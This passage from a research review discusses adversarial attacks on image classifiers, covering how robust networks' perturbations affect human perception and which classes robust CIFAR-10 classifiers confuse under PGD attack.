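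PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to 0.00%, similar to the 0.07% for an ordinary network under the same attack. Bai and colleagues then reset the filler pixels of the attacked images to their constant value, and accuracy returned to 88.11%. The remaining changes to the original pixels rarely changed the label on their own.

Bai and colleagues conclude that the attack concentrates its perturbation on the filler pixels. But PGD's sign steps move every pixel with a non-zero slope equally far, so the concentration must be in the perturbation's effect, and filler pixels outnumber the others by 24 to 1. The attack was also not adapted to the reset. An attacker who changed only the original pixels might do much better, so the 88.11% does not measure robustness.

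The recovery also depends on how much the images are enlarged. When Bai and colleagues enlarged them by a factor of 2, 4 or 8 instead of 5, resetting the filler pixels restored accuracy to only 0.01%, 12.67% and 7.13%. The network's first layer moves its window two pixels at a time. They think that with these factors the window keeps landing on the same part of the filler pattern, so the network learns less clearly that those pixels are constant.

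### What people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether perturbations from robust networks change what people see. They ran PGD on several versions of ResNet-50, with 200 to 2,000 steps depending on the budget. They then recruited 119 people online to view the pictures. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the viewer then chose one of nine kinds of animal.

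When perturbations of up to 30 came from a network adversarially trained at a Euclidean budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the perturbations targeted a chosen animal, about 60% of answers named it, compared with 11% expected by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers.

A perturbation of Euclidean length 30 is small compared with the distance between two ImageNet photographs, typically about 130, but large compared with a standard attack. For images of this size, a budget of 4/255 allows a length of at most about 6. In the targeted test, the share of people choosing the target passed 10% only at a budget of about 9. The experiment therefore shows that robust networks and people respond to some of the same features, but it does not show that standard attacks on photographs mislead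 people.

On some classifiers, attacks within standard budgets may be enough to change what people see in an image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks with a budget of 8/255 on a classifier that combines several resolutions of the same image. One attack turned a house into what both the classifier and most viewers called a road, and another made the sea look like a mountain. If people agree with the new label, it is doubtful that the classifier has made an error. The note doesn't report how often this happened.

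Agreement between robust classifiers and people also has limits. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to get different labels from two of their four robust classifiers. Sixty people chose between the two labels. The four classifiers matched these choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because each answer matched exactly one of the two classifiers, so the result shows only that none of the four did much better than the others.

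Their results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because those classifiers weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training covers slightly altered photographs, and these pictures fall outside that range. Long attacks with large perturbation budgets also produce images outside it, and a robust classifier's new label for those images may differ from the one people would choose.

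### Which classes robust classifiers confuse

Robust accuracy varies greatly from class to class. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD. Its robust accuracy was 52.1% overall, 71.6% for automobiles and 25.3% for cats. Because an average hides such gaps, *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) measures the error on the worst class under attack.

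When attacked, classifiers trained to resist attack mainly confuse a few pairs of classes. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, ran Auto-PGD on 19 such CIFAR-10 classifiers. The most common confusions were cat with dog, automobile with truck, airplane with ship, and deer with frog or bird, and they mostly went in both directions. Some of these pairs look alike, and others share a background, such as the blue behind airplanes and ships. The 17 most robust classifiers also tended to fail on the same images. Under attack, all 17 classified 3,319 of the 10,000 test images correctly and misclassified another 2,471.

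Adversarial training seems to strengthen this pattern. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) compared an ordinary and a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using PGD to target each wrong class. Attacks from an animal to a vehicle, or the reverse, were harder than attacks within either group, especially on the robust network. These studies are several years old, so newer classifiers may behave differently. Bunzel dates the 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench's 8/255 list to between 2018 and 2024.

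Tian and colleagues also tested whether an attack that reached one wrong class could have reached another. Their network labelled 200 attacked cat images "dog". When they removed all dogs from the training set, retrained the network and repeated the attack, 119 of the 200 images kept the label "cat". For most of the images, "dog" may therefore have been the only wrong class within the perturbation budget. If so, the attack could not have passed through a different wrong class on the way. The test is indirect, because retraining changes the boundaries somewhat everywhere. Its result still fits the finding by Yamamura and colleagues that the leading wrong class rarely changes when Auto-PGD attacks robust classifiers.

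Small changes to the images or the training can redirect the attack. Tian and colleagues took a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises predictions for changing under attack. They attacked all 1,000 cat images in the test set, then repeated the attack after replacing the backgrounds with plain white. In a third test, they kept the white backgrounds and used a network trained with a weaker penalty for dog images. The table shows how many cats received each label:

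| Label | No attack | Attack | Attack, white background | Attack, white background, weaker penalty for dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 710 | 262 | 403 | 435 |
| dog | 88 | 254 | 136 | 84 |
| frog | 64 | 139 | 116 | 111 |
| deer | 38 | 113 | 80 | 72 |
| bird | 43 | 82 | 72 | 80 |
| horse | 15 | 53 | 38 | 35 |
| airplane | 18 | 34 | 76 | 93 |
| truck | 14 | 33 | 50 | 56 |
| automobile | 4 | 16 | 22 | 31 |
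| ship | 6 | 14 | 7 | 3 |

The attack added 448 errors on the original images, and the number of cats labelled "dog" rose by 166. With white backgrounds and the weaker penalty, "dog" fell from the most common wrong label to third, behind "frog" and "airplane". In a separate test on the original backgrounds, weakening the penalty from 6 to 0.5 raised robust accuracy for cats from 26.2% to 33.6% but lowered it for dogs from 43.0% to 34.1%.

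Tian and colleagues could choose which classes a network would confuse under attack by changing the backgrounds of its training images. They added coloured backgrounds to MNIST's handwritten digits, giving some digits the same colour, and adversarially trained a network on these images. Under attack, the network confused digits that shared a background colour, regardless of their shapes. On clean images, the backgrounds had much less influence.
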